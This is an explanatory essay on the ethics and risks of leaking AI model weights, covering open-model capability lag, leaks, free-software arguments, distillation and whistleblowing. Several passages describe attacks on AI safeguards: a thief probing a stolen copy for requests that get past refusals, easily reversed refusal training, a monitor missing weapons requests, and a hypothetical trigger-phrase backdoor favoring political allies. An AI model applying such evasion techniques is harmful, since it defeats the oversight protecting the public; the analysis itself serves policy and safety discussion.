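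Hacking is harder to filter because it overlaps with ordinary programming. In October 2026 Moonshot AI said it had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model, K3, had scored 33 per cent, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the increase between the two models. A company that sells a programming model can't filter much further without damaging its product.

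Moonshot's result does not show how quickly someone could restore the missing skill by further training. The 81 per cent also comes from only one test, so it can't show whether the lost ability was the part real attackers need.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models add to the danger from closed ones mainly by letting people use an ability without supervision. How soon an ability reaches the public this way depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

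*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

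Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Mozilla compared the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months. Since the length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, the best of them can handle tasks

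2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open ones can.

The lag in hacking ability appears to be longer. In July AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full break-in requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as models released four months earlier, and about as well on the network as one released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, similarly found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on hacking.

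Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, which used different tests, implies about five months. Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long attempts on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models it resembled.

### What a leak would add

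The gap between open and closed models largely determines how much harm a leak could do. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score around 1 September 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled it on 4 November. If someone had leaked Fable 5.1's weights on the first date, the public would have had a model about that capable 64 days early. A leak on the second date would have added little, because anyone could lawfully download a model about as good.

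These estimates cover only closed models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a stolen model were four months ahead of the best models on sale, and open models were three months behind those, no open model would match the stolen one for about seven months.

Models with equal overall scores can also differ greatly in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on a broad mixture of tests after Moonshot had deliberately reduced Kimi's knowledge of cyberattacks. If open developers start routinely filtering dangerous biology out of their training data, open models may never catch up in that field. A leaked model trained without such filtering could then create a danger that would otherwise never have arisen.

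Defenders can use the months before attackers catch up to find and repair security flaws. AISI describes this gap as preparation time. Fasano and colleagues write that the selected organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. If somebody had leaked Mythos's weights in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws while most of them were still unrepaired.

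People disagree about how well defenders use the time a delay gives them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His example suggests that a few months' delay helps most when organisations use it to make repairs, which many hospitals won't have done.

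A commentary on the national-security site Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. That may well be right in the long run, but a leak would shorten the time defenders have to prepare.

### Why a leak could be worse than a planned release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can adapt the model for release, as OpenAI and Moonshot did. A developer that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to remove dangerous knowledge, which its paying customers may want for legitimate work. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model without being able to rule out that it could help people make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update lists the precautions they took, including usage controls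 and real-time monitoring, neither of which would come with a stolen copy of the weights.

The thief might also take an unfinished version of the model that the developer had not yet trained to refuse requests. Refusal training is easy to reverse, so an unfinished version would save a skilled group little effort, but it would help people who could not have reversed the training themselves.

A planned release gives defenders some warning. Z.ai announced its concerns about GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing the weights, and its security partners could use the model in the meantime. Two weeks is not long to repair software, but after a leak, defenders and attackers would get the model on the same day, and many defenders would hesitate to use an illegal copy.

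If a thief shares a stolen model only with a government or a criminal group, defenders may not know that they need to prepare defences. They can't examine the model, recognise its methods or test their systems against it. Far fewer people get the model than in a public leak, which rules out most casual misuse. But Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and adapting these models takes so much hardware and expertise. Such groups are also the most likely to steal a model and keep the theft secret.

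A stolen model could also endanger the developer's own customers. If the company still sells access to the model, a thief can test requests on the stolen copy for as long as they like to find ones that get past its refusals, and the company would see none of this testing. The thief could then try the successful requests on the version that customers use, though filters on the company's servers might catch some of them.

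## How does taking a company's model differ from publishing one's own software?

People who defend leaks often appeal to programmers' decades-old tradition of sharing their work. The most developed moral theory of that tradition comes from the free software movement, whose founder, Richard Stallman, considers closed software unjust, not merely inconvenient. If any argument for sharing software gives outsiders a right to a company's model, it should be his.

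### Stallman's argument against owners

Stallman launched the GNU Project in 1983 to write a complete operating system that anyone could use, change and share. At the time, companies required a nondisclosure agreement even for a runnable copy of a modern operating system. In his history of the GNU Project, he objects that people had to agree not to share before they could start using a modern computer.

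The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a free program as one whose users have four freedoms, numbered from zero:

- freedom 0, to run the program for any purpose;
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it;
- freedom 2, to pass on copies;
- freedom 3, to pass on changed versions.

Freedoms 1 and 3 require the source code. Price doesn't matter, and a company may charge for a free program.

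Stallman argues in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* that if users don't control a program, its developer uses it to control them, and will be tempted to spy on them or restrict what they can do. In *Why Software Should Not Have Owners*, he writes that copyright took little from ordinary readers when only people with printing presses could copy books in quantity. Now that computers let everybody copy, he argues, the same law stops people from helping each other. He thinks it is wrong to refuse a friend who asks for a copy of a program, whatever the licence says.

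Many programmers who publish their own code reject Stallman's view that proprietary software oppresses its users. A customer may knowingly accept restrictions in exchange for a better product, and it is hard to see who has oppressed that customer. But suppose Stallman is right.

### Would it permit taking code?

The free software movement wrote its own replacements for proprietary software. GNU imitates Unix, a proprietary operating system, and its programmers installed Unix on their computers in the 1980s. The GNU Project's *Categories of Free and Nonfree Software* defends this because they were using Unix to write a free substitute for it. Contributors must never consult Unix source code for their work on GNU. The project advises anyone who vaguely remembers a Unix program's internals to organise the GNU version differently. For example, Unix tools were generally written to save memory,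 so a GNU programmer could aim for speed instead and load a whole file at once.

This rule is weak evidence of what Stallman thinks about copying, because it comes from a chapter of the *GNU Coding Standards* on avoiding legal difficulties. A court could have stopped people from using a free system that contained Unix code. His essays are better evidence. He writes that distributing a program without the four freedoms mistreats its users, but that someone who writes a program and uses it privately wrongs nobody. On this view, people who have a copy should be free to share it, but nobody is owed a copy.

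The GNU Project accepts that, in rare cases, a program might be so important that withholding it wrongs humanity. Someone could argue that a leading AI model is such a program. If so, the developer would have a duty to publish it, but a stranger would need a further argument to justify enforcing that duty by taking the files.

The company behind a closed AI model keeps the weights and sells the answers, so the model is neither fully private nor fully distributed. Stallman calls this kind of arrangement "Service as a Software Substitute", meaning that people use someone else's server for computing they could in principle do with their own copy of a program. *Who does that server really serve?* uses a translation website as its example. Stallman considers these services as bad as proprietary software with spyware and a back door, because users must hand over their data and the operator can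 change the program at any time. Most of what customers do with Claude or ChatGPT would count. He proposes refusing the service and helping to build a free replacement, but does not suggest copying the program off the server.

His argument goes further for people who lawfully received a copy after promising not to share it. He calls keeping such a promise evil and breaking it "a lesser evil", and adds that an upright person would never have made it. On this view, a researcher who received LLaMA from Meta and gave it to a colleague behaved better than one who refused to share it. The case of the employee who leaked Miqu is less clear, because Mistral had given the model to the employee's company. The argument does not support the intruder who entered NovelAI's repositories, because the company had kept those files to itself.

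### Consent, secrecy and who did the work

A programmer who publishes her own program is deciding what happens to her own work, but a leaker is deciding for other people. Stallman would answer that owners have no right to stop users from sharing copies. But to reach private weights, an outsider has to enter a computer system without permission or misuse a login, and an insider has to betray an employer's trust. These acts need a justification even if nobody can own software. Similarly, someone who breaks into a house to photograph a diary wrongs the writer even without taking the diary.

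The diary example also shows what is wrong with a common defence of leaks, that copying takes nothing because the owner still has the file. The owner of a secret loses the secrecy and can't get it back, whereas one more copy of a published program changes very little. A company's interest in secrecy is usually commercial and deserves less sympathy than a diarist's. Still, a model's weights may contain passages about private individuals, memorised from the training data, and those people have done nothing to forfeit their privacy.

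People who helped to build a model have a better claim to decide its future than strangers do. But hundreds of people build a large model, and if each could publish it alone, one person who wanted it released could overrule all the others. Most of them also agreed, in return for a salary, that the company would own the result. Whether that ownership deserves moral respect as well as legal protection depends on why anyone should own a model.

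### Labor and personality

The oldest argument comes from John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), which held that the earth originally belonged to everyone in common but that each person owns their own labor. Someone who picks apples from a wild tree mixes their labor with the apples and so comes to own them, provided that "enough, and as good" remains for others. A developer could claim its weights on the same grounds, because its engineers designed the model and ran the training, and they sold that labor to the company.

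But the engineers worked on material that other people had made. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a man who pours his can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted his juice. A company that adds its engineering to trillions of words written by others isn't wasting its work, but it's still unclear how much of the result it should own. Edwin Hettinger's *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989) argues that all inventors and writers build on earlier people's ideas, so the last contributor doesn't deserve the whole market value of the result. Hettinger adds that hard work may deserve a reward without deserving ownership, just as a teacher earns a salary without owning any part of her students.

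Seana Shiffrin raises a more fundamental objection in *Lockean Arguments for Private Intellectual Property* (2001). She argues that Locke's own premises favor leaving most intellectual works in common. Locke allowed people to take apples out of common ownership because nobody can eat an apple that everyone else is also eating, but everybody can use an idea at the same time. Her argument applies well to weights, because thousands of people can run copies of one model at once, but not to the chips, which can serve only a limited number of users. A Lockean could therefore respect a company's ownership of its servers, and condemn anyone who breaks into them, while doubting that the company has a natural right to stop people from copying files that are already public.

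A different tradition, going back to Hegel, justifies property as a way for people to express and develop themselves. Margaret Jane Radin's *Property and Personhood* (1982) contrasts a wedding ring on its owner's finger with the same ring in a jeweller's shop. Money could compensate the jeweller for losing the ring, but not the wearer. Weights that a company holds to earn revenue are like the jeweller's stock. On this view, some of the people behind the training data have stronger claims. If someone leaks a model that imitates one singer's voice, the singer may have more reason to object than the company that trained it.

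### Cost and incentives

Companies have a better argument based on the cost of training. A leading model is so expensive to develop and so cheap to copy that a company may not build one if it expects others to take it. Without relying on a natural right, this argument treats exclusive control as a bargain in which the public accepts restrictions on today's models to get more and better ones later. Hettinger called this paradoxical, because the law limits the use of intellectual works in order to increase it, and he argued that the bargain is justified only if less restrictive methods, such as public funding, would do worse.

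An invented example shows how leaks affect the bargain. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and earns $40 million a month, after running costs, for the twelve months before it becomes outdated. Without a leak it earns $480 million. A leak after two months threatens the remaining $400 million, so

expected income = 480 − 400 × *p* × *s* (in millions of dollars),

where *p* is the probability of a leak and *s* is the share of the remaining income that it destroys. If a leak destroys everything (*s* = 1), the model is a bad investment once *p* exceeds 45 per cent. If half the income survives because businesses avoid leaked models, the company can tolerate a probability of 90 per cent.

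The second assumption is closer to what has happened so far. Mistral and Meta kept training models after their leaks, and NovelAI stayed in business. But businesses avoid leaked models largely because using them is legally risky. If everyone were entitled to publish any model they obtained, commercial hosts could sell it openly, and both *p* and *s* would rise. The incentive argument is therefore much stronger against a general right to leak than against any single leak.

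Stallman argues that programmers don't need to get rich and that a typical income is incentive enough. He lived for years on paid improvements to his own free programs, and several chip companies, including Intel and Motorola, jointly funded GNU's compiler. These methods pay for programmers' time, which was most of what GNU needed. A large model also requires enormous numbers of chips before anyone knows whether it will work. Moonshot and other open-weight developers find the money, but they decide in advance to publish and can choose a licence and business plan to suit. A leak forces publication on a company that had planned for something else.

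### Readability and danger to others

People who publish their own source code can read what they are giving away. *What is Free Software?* defines source code as the form of a program that people prefer for making changes. Weights partly fit this definition because developers change a model by fine-tuning them, but nobody can study weights by reading them. In slides for FOSDEM 2025, a conference for free-software developers, the Free Software Foundation (FSF) noted that the parts of a machine-learning system that aren't software have no equivalent of source code.

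FOSS Force quotes the FSF's position that a machine-learning application isn't free unless its training data and the scripts that process the data also give users the four freedoms. The FSF accepts that there may be valid moral reasons for some systems to be nonfree. By the FSF's standard, a leak of weights alone wouldn't make a model free, even if the developer had no right to object. People could run and copy the model, but their ability to study and change it would be limited.

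A leaker who can't interpret a model's weights can't tell from them what dangerous abilities they are releasing. The danger has little to do with who owns the model. If criminals use it to lock a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers the same harm whether the developer or a thief released it. Someone who publishes a dangerous program of their own is also responsible for the foreseeable harm. The practical difference is that a developer can test its model before deciding whether to publish it, while a leaker usually lacks the time, equipment or records to do so.

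Free software ethics offers little guidance here, because it is mainly about how developers treat users, and the victim of a fraud is often neither. The FSF even objects to licences that prohibit harmful uses such as surveillance, calling them unethical as well as nonfree, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* (2026). Someone can believe that criminal law should deal with harmful uses and still think some models are too dangerous to publish. Stallman's principles permit a developer to keep such a model private but not to sell access to it, and most AI companies sell access to their models.

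### Companies trained on other people's work

AI companies copied books, articles, pictures and code by millions of people, mostly without asking, and now object when others copy the resulting models. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, a judge had already found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not.

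Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reports that Deven Desai, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said Anthropic should simply have bought the books, which cost about $20 each. Buying 500,000 books at that price would cost $10 million, or 1/150 of the $1.5 billion settlement. But buying a book isn't the same as asking its author, so the moral complaint would remain even if a company had paid for every book.

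If an AI developer may learn from other people's work without permission because the model is something new, it can't easily complain when others learn from its model. If it needed permission and didn't get it, it built its product partly by wronging people and has a poor claim to everything the product earns. Either way, its claim to exclusive control is weaker than that of a novelist who wrote a book alone.

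Authors may have a claim on a company's model, but that doesn't entitle a leaker with a stolen login to publish it. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. The boy didn't own the jewel, but the court made the goldsmith pay because a finder has a better right than anyone except the true owner. Likewise, a company's claim to its model could be weak against authors and still be good against a leaker.

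Authors may also have different goals than a leaker does. Some want money, and others want companies to stop using their work. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book. Ropes & Gray (2025), a law firm, explains that it covers only past conduct and doesn't release claims over what Claude writes, so authors still have something to bargain with. Publishing the weights wouldn't pay any of them. It would also mean that a later agreement to retrain or withdraw the model couldn't remove the copies already published, which is worst for authors who never wanted their work in it.

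At least one copyright holder, the Free Software Foundation (FSF), wants openness. It owns the copyright in *Free as in Freedom*, a book about Stallman that was found in Anthropic's training data. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* reports that the book's licence lets people use it for any purpose. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes the foundation's statement that, if it joined such a lawsuit and won, it would ask for "user freedom as compensation". The foundation urged Anthropic to give users its models together with the training data, settings and source code.

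The Free Software Foundation's position comes closest to turning the complaint about training data into an argument for publication. But the foundation wants the company itself to publish, as a remedy once a wrong has been proven, and it can't speak for the owners of hundreds of thousands of other books. A leaker has even less authority to choose that remedy for them.

One could also argue that a company training a model on the writing of much of humanity owes something to the public as a whole. That is a good reason to consider taxes, cheap public access or a limit on how long companies may keep old weights secret, all of which the public should decide together. The argument also weakens the company's claim to the model, so a leaker wrongs the company less, but it doesn't reduce the wrong to authors or to people the model might harm.

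### When the makers disagree: Runway and Stability AI

Sometimes a model's publisher is also one of its makers. In October 2022 Runway, a company that makes video tools, put version 1.5 of the image model Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face. Stability AI, the company most people associated with the model, asked for its removal and called the release a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion of the request, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, marked the files as disputed and invited both companies to explain themselves there.

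Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had developed Stable Diffusion, and that its makers had already released it under an open licence. He denied any breach and thanked Stability "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability withdrew its request, and the files stayed up.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, from that August, supported much of this. It credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work, with help from Stability's team and two volunteer research groups, EleutherAI and LAION. Runway and the university had strong claims under a labor theory, as did Stability under an incentive theory, because it had supplied the expensive computing. LAION had collected the links to the training pictures, and nobody had asked the artists for permission.

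The licence on earlier versions favored Runway, since it let people distribute the model and anything derived from it. But the licence would not have settled the matter if Runway had promised Stability to wait, and it is unclear from the public exchange whether Runway had. Stability's chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, explained the company's reason for waiting that week, writing that it wanted to address worries from regulators and the public about harmful uses.

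The Stable Diffusion licence allowed NovelAI to share its modified models but didn't require it to. One commenter nonetheless argued that everybody had a right to the leaked NovelAI files because the company had built its models on Stable Diffusion. Even the GNU General Public License lets people keep their changes to a program private, and requires them to supply the source code only if they distribute the changed program.

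The dispute also shows how one partner can end up deciding for the rest. The most cautious partner can block a release forever if everyone must consent, but letting any partner publish alone means the most eager one makes a permanent decision for all of them. Runway's version was available to download while the companies argued, so a later finding in Stability's favor could not have restored its control over the model. Partners can avoid this by agreeing before training starts on who may publish and when, which costs little compared with the computing.

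### Distillation: learning from answers

Distillation is harder to judge because it involves taking no files. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called this a violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese companies of similar campaigns. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he warned that distillation could also strip out the original models' safeguards.

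Anthropic's largest accusation came in a letter of 10 June to two senior senators. As reported by Euronext, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That works out at

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day,

which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the volume from one account would hardly have looked suspicious. The questions concentrated on software engineering and on carrying out long tasks independently, two of Claude's most valuable skills, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

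On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, which the NSA announced on its website. It named StepFun, Z.ai and the four companies that Anthropic had accused. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed the American models each company had targeted since late 2024 and described how the companies had disguised their requests. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Ten days later, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

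The advisory makes Anthropic's charge more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records. Neither the number of exchanges nor the number of accounts shows how much any Chinese model gained. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, but can't make them equal.

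If the charge is accurate, the operators lied about who they were, and that is wrong whatever one thinks of intellectual property. Learning from the answers is harder to condemn. Claude's answers aren't secret, because Anthropic sells them. Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". Distillers can also avoid using false accounts by buying other customers' conversations, which Martindale describes as much harder to stop. In 2023, the makers of Vicuna openly trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, without paying for them.

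Distillation resembles GNU's reimplementation of Unix, since both produce something that behaves like the original without copying its internal workings. But GNU's programmers worked out for themselves how to make each program behave as it should. A distiller trains a new model on the original model's answers, so the original developer's spending directly reduces a competitor's costs.

That is also how many authors describe what AI companies did with their books. Anthropic can point out that its customers agree not to build competing models with Claude's answers, whereas people who buy a book usually make no such promise to its author. This difference is real, but it makes distillation without deception a broken agreement, not theft. A company that defends learning from published books without permission can consistently object to fake accounts and broken contracts, but not to learning from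 somebody else's output in itself.

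## Can leaking a model be justified, and may others use what leaked?

Nobody has a general right to publish a company's model, but companies can use secrecy to hide things the public needs to know. Philosophers have studied this conflict mainly through leaks of government secrets. Their most common examples are Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks about 700,000 documents in 2010, and Edward Snowden, a contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013.

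### Conditions for a justified leak

One of the earliest accounts of whistleblowing, Sissela Bok's *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980), describes whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from inside their own organisation about neglect or abuse that threatens the public. In Bok's view, whistleblowing combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation, and each brings its own duty. As dissenters, whistleblowers must get their facts right. Because they are breaching loyalty, they should try less drastic routes first. As accusers, they owe the accused fairness, which usually means making the charge openly.

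The political theorist Rahul Sagar proposes five conditions for officials who leak state secrets. Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book of the same name, lists them:

1. the leak reveals an abuse of public authority;
2. the evidence is clear and convincing;
3. the threat to public safety is not out of proportion;
4. the leaker discloses no more than necessary;
5. the leaker acts openly.

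According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, the fourth condition also means complaining internally before going to a legislature or the press.

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Candice Delmas (2015) sets out three conditions for justifiably leaking government secrets. The government must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that citizens ought to know about and debate. The leaker must have tried lawful routes first, unless these would be useless. The leaker must also take serious precautions against harm, such as editing the documents and choosing carefully who receives them. Delmas doesn't treat these as strict requirements. She thinks Chelsea Manning should have edited the diplomatic cables, because they identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence, but she also thinks the benefit to public debate may still have justified the leak.

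These writers disagree most about whether leakers must answer for what they did. John Rawls's well-known account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, requires people who break the law on principle to act publicly and accept the legal consequences. Sagar wants leakers to give their names, except in cases of gross wrongdoing. Aftergood was troubled that Snowden fled, and suggests that his refusal to defend himself in court was arguably a deeper breach of faith than breaking his secrecy agreement.

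Delmas rejects the requirement and accepts anonymous leaks, because leakers can prove their sincerity in other ways and the official routes can be dangerous. Thomas Drake complained about NSA surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and Congress before giving unclassified documents to a newspaper, and he was charged under the Espionage Act. Kimberley Brownlee, in *The Civil Disobedience of Edward Snowden* (2016), also rejects Rawls's test and counts any constrained, conscientious and communicative breach of law as civil disobedience. Delmas instead classes leaks as "uncivil" disobedience that may still be justified, so she and Brownlee disagree more about what to call Snowden's leak than about whether it was justified.

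Another dispute is about who should judge whether a leak serves the public. Sagar argues that leaking should stay illegal because no single official can know which disclosures will do so. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, replies that Sagar overestimates the damage leaks do and that his rules are impractical and too restrictive. William Scheuerman (2015), also answering Sagar, argues that in Snowden's case it was the officials who were irresponsible.

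Leaks from companies are in one respect easier to justify than leaks from governments. Delmas's main objection to leaking state secrets is that the leaker overrides a division of power that citizens have chosen democratically, which doesn't apply to AI companies because nobody elected them. Ronald Duska's view is even stronger. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, he holds that a company isn't the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. But citizens have a broad claim to know what a government does in their name, while their claim on a company is narrower and depends mostly on whether it is endangering or deceiving people.

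Bok thinks risks far in the future lack the immediacy that makes an alarm compelling. This limit matters for AI because many worried employees fear models that don't exist yet. It seems too strict for a disaster that nobody could reverse, but she is right that distant dangers are harder to prove. A leaker who relies on a forecast should disclose less than one who has a record of something that has already happened.

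### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI company tells the public that it monitors every use of its best model for attempts to build weapons. An engineer finds an internal report showing that the monitor has missed a third of test requests for months and that managers knew. She complains twice and gets no answer. She then removes her colleagues' names and the details of which requests get through, and gives the twelve-page report to a journalist.

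This leak meets nearly all the conditions. The twelve-page report is enough to prove both the failure and what managers knew about it. Copying the company's entire email archive would have been much harder to defend. The news might encourage a few people to exploit the failure before the company repairs the monitor, but the engineer has withheld the part they would need most. If she stays anonymous, Delmas would not object, but Sagar would have to decide whether this is gross wrongdoing.

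In the second case, a chat app promises never to store conversations held in its private mode. A programmer sees that the app's source code copies them to a database used for training. The users have a strong claim to know this, and readers can check the code themselves. But the company might never have switched that feature on, so the programmer also needs evidence that the app is storing the conversations, such as a configuration file or an internal message.

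The relevant code might be 200 lines in a program of 500,000. Publishing the whole program would expose security flaws and years of unrelated work. The programmer could instead publish only the relevant lines, after showing the whole program to an independent expert who could confirm that the extract is genuine and fairly chosen. The same approach would have worked if an Anthropic employee had deliberately exposed Claude Code's "undercover mode", because the instructions were a tiny part of the program.

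A case from 2010 shows how a leaker can undermine a useful discovery by taking too much data. In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017) describe a group that found an AT&T web service that revealed iPad users' email addresses. A handful of addresses would have proved the flaw, but the group collected 114,000, passed them to a news site and told other people about the flaw without contacting AT&T. Thomas and colleagues judge this unethical, although looking for flaws without permission can be acceptable.

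In the third case, an employee believes that an unreleased model can help beginners attack hospitals. The company denies this, and he publishes the full weights to prove his claim.

Leaked weights are poor evidence of a company's misconduct. *A justification of whistleblowing* argues that a disclosure should be informative as well as truthful and supported by evidence, and a file of unlabeled numbers informs nobody until someone with suitable hardware tests it. The tests would show what the model can do, but not what managers knew or whether they lied. The company's own test results and internal messages would show all of that in a few pages. If the model were already on sale, outsiders could test it without a leak.

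Someone who leaks a model's weights also can't limit what he discloses. Manning could have removed names from the cables, but nobody knows how to cleanly remove a dangerous ability from a finished set of weights while leaving the evidence for it intact. Publishing half of the file would prove almost nothing, so the leaker would have to publish all of it and give others every ability the model has.

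The leak harms people who had no part in the company's deception. Worse, the more accurate the employee's warning is, the more damage his leak does. If the model can help beginners attack hospitals, he has given it to them. The leak is less dangerous if the model can't do this, but then he had no safety failure to expose.

Weights could occasionally be essential evidence. For example, a company might secretly train a model to favor its owner's political allies when it sees a particular phrase, then destroy the records. Ordinary tests would probably miss the phrase, and finding it might require examining the model's activations. An employee could still give a sealed copy to a court or regulator that can arrange an examination. The copy could be stolen, but this would come much closer than a public download to disclosing no more than necessary.

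### When secrecy itself is the complaint

Some people would reject these cases' focus on a particular lie or failure. In their view, the wrong is that a few executives secretly control a very powerful technology, and publishing the weights would directly remedy it. Delmas's first condition gives them some support, because it covers policies that the public ought to debate even if nobody has broken a law. One of her examples is the count of deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Compiling it was not wrong, but the White House had denied having it. The public would have at least as good a reason to demand information if a company secretly used a model far more capable than any on the market to influence elections or financial markets.

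But this is an argument for telling people that the model exists, what it can do and how the company uses it, which leaked documents can do. Leaking the weights changes who has power, though perhaps not in the way the leaker hopes. The company would keep its own copy, its chips and its staff, and could start training a better model the next day. If the model were as large as Kimi K3, governments and other large companies would benefit long before ordinary citizens did.

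The leaker would also be exercising the kind of power he objects to. One unelected person would have decided, secretly and for everybody, who gets a dangerous technology. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them tends to decide for all. Suppose that leaking a certain model would be a mistake, that 200 employees could do it, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is justified. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

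1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figure could be quite different. The same calculation applies to leaking a memo, but the company can answer a misleading memo and other employees can correct it, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken release of weights.

The argument is strongest in an emergency. Delmas holds that nobody has a duty to respect the division of power in a tyranny. If a company were about to use its model to help overthrow an elected government, and the police and courts were on its side, an employee might reasonably think that spreading the weights was the only way to let others resist. The employee would need good evidence of the plan, and good reason to believe that the public could use the model for defence in time and that a warning or sabotage would not work as well. Someone could be in that position, but a general distrust of AI companies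 is far from enough to establish that they are.

### What an employee can do instead

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". That term covers certain ways in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

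The engineer who found the faulty weapons monitor would probably qualify for protection under SB 53 if monitoring were part of her job. The programmer who discovered the stored chats probably would not, since a breach of privacy isn't a catastrophic risk. However, an older California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Federal trade-secret law also lets people show secret material in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 does not list journalists among the protected recipients, and none of these laws permits posting weights online.

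The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further. It can protect someone who goes public after official reports have produced no proper response, or when there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The directive also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for similar rules in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted anonymous ways to reach company boards, regulators and independent experts, and protection for people who went public after other processes had failed. They also accepted that anyone raising a concern should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Publishing a model's weights would hardly ever meet that standard, though releasing a document about a safety failure could.

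If an employee reports a concern to a regulator whose officials can't tell a serious test result from a harmless one, they may do nothing for months, and the employee then has a better case for approaching a journalist. Snowden gave his documents to reporters, who chose and edited what they published, and Delmas calls his manner of leaking "quite exemplary". A journalist can also ask the company for an explanation, which might reveal that the employee has misunderstood a report.

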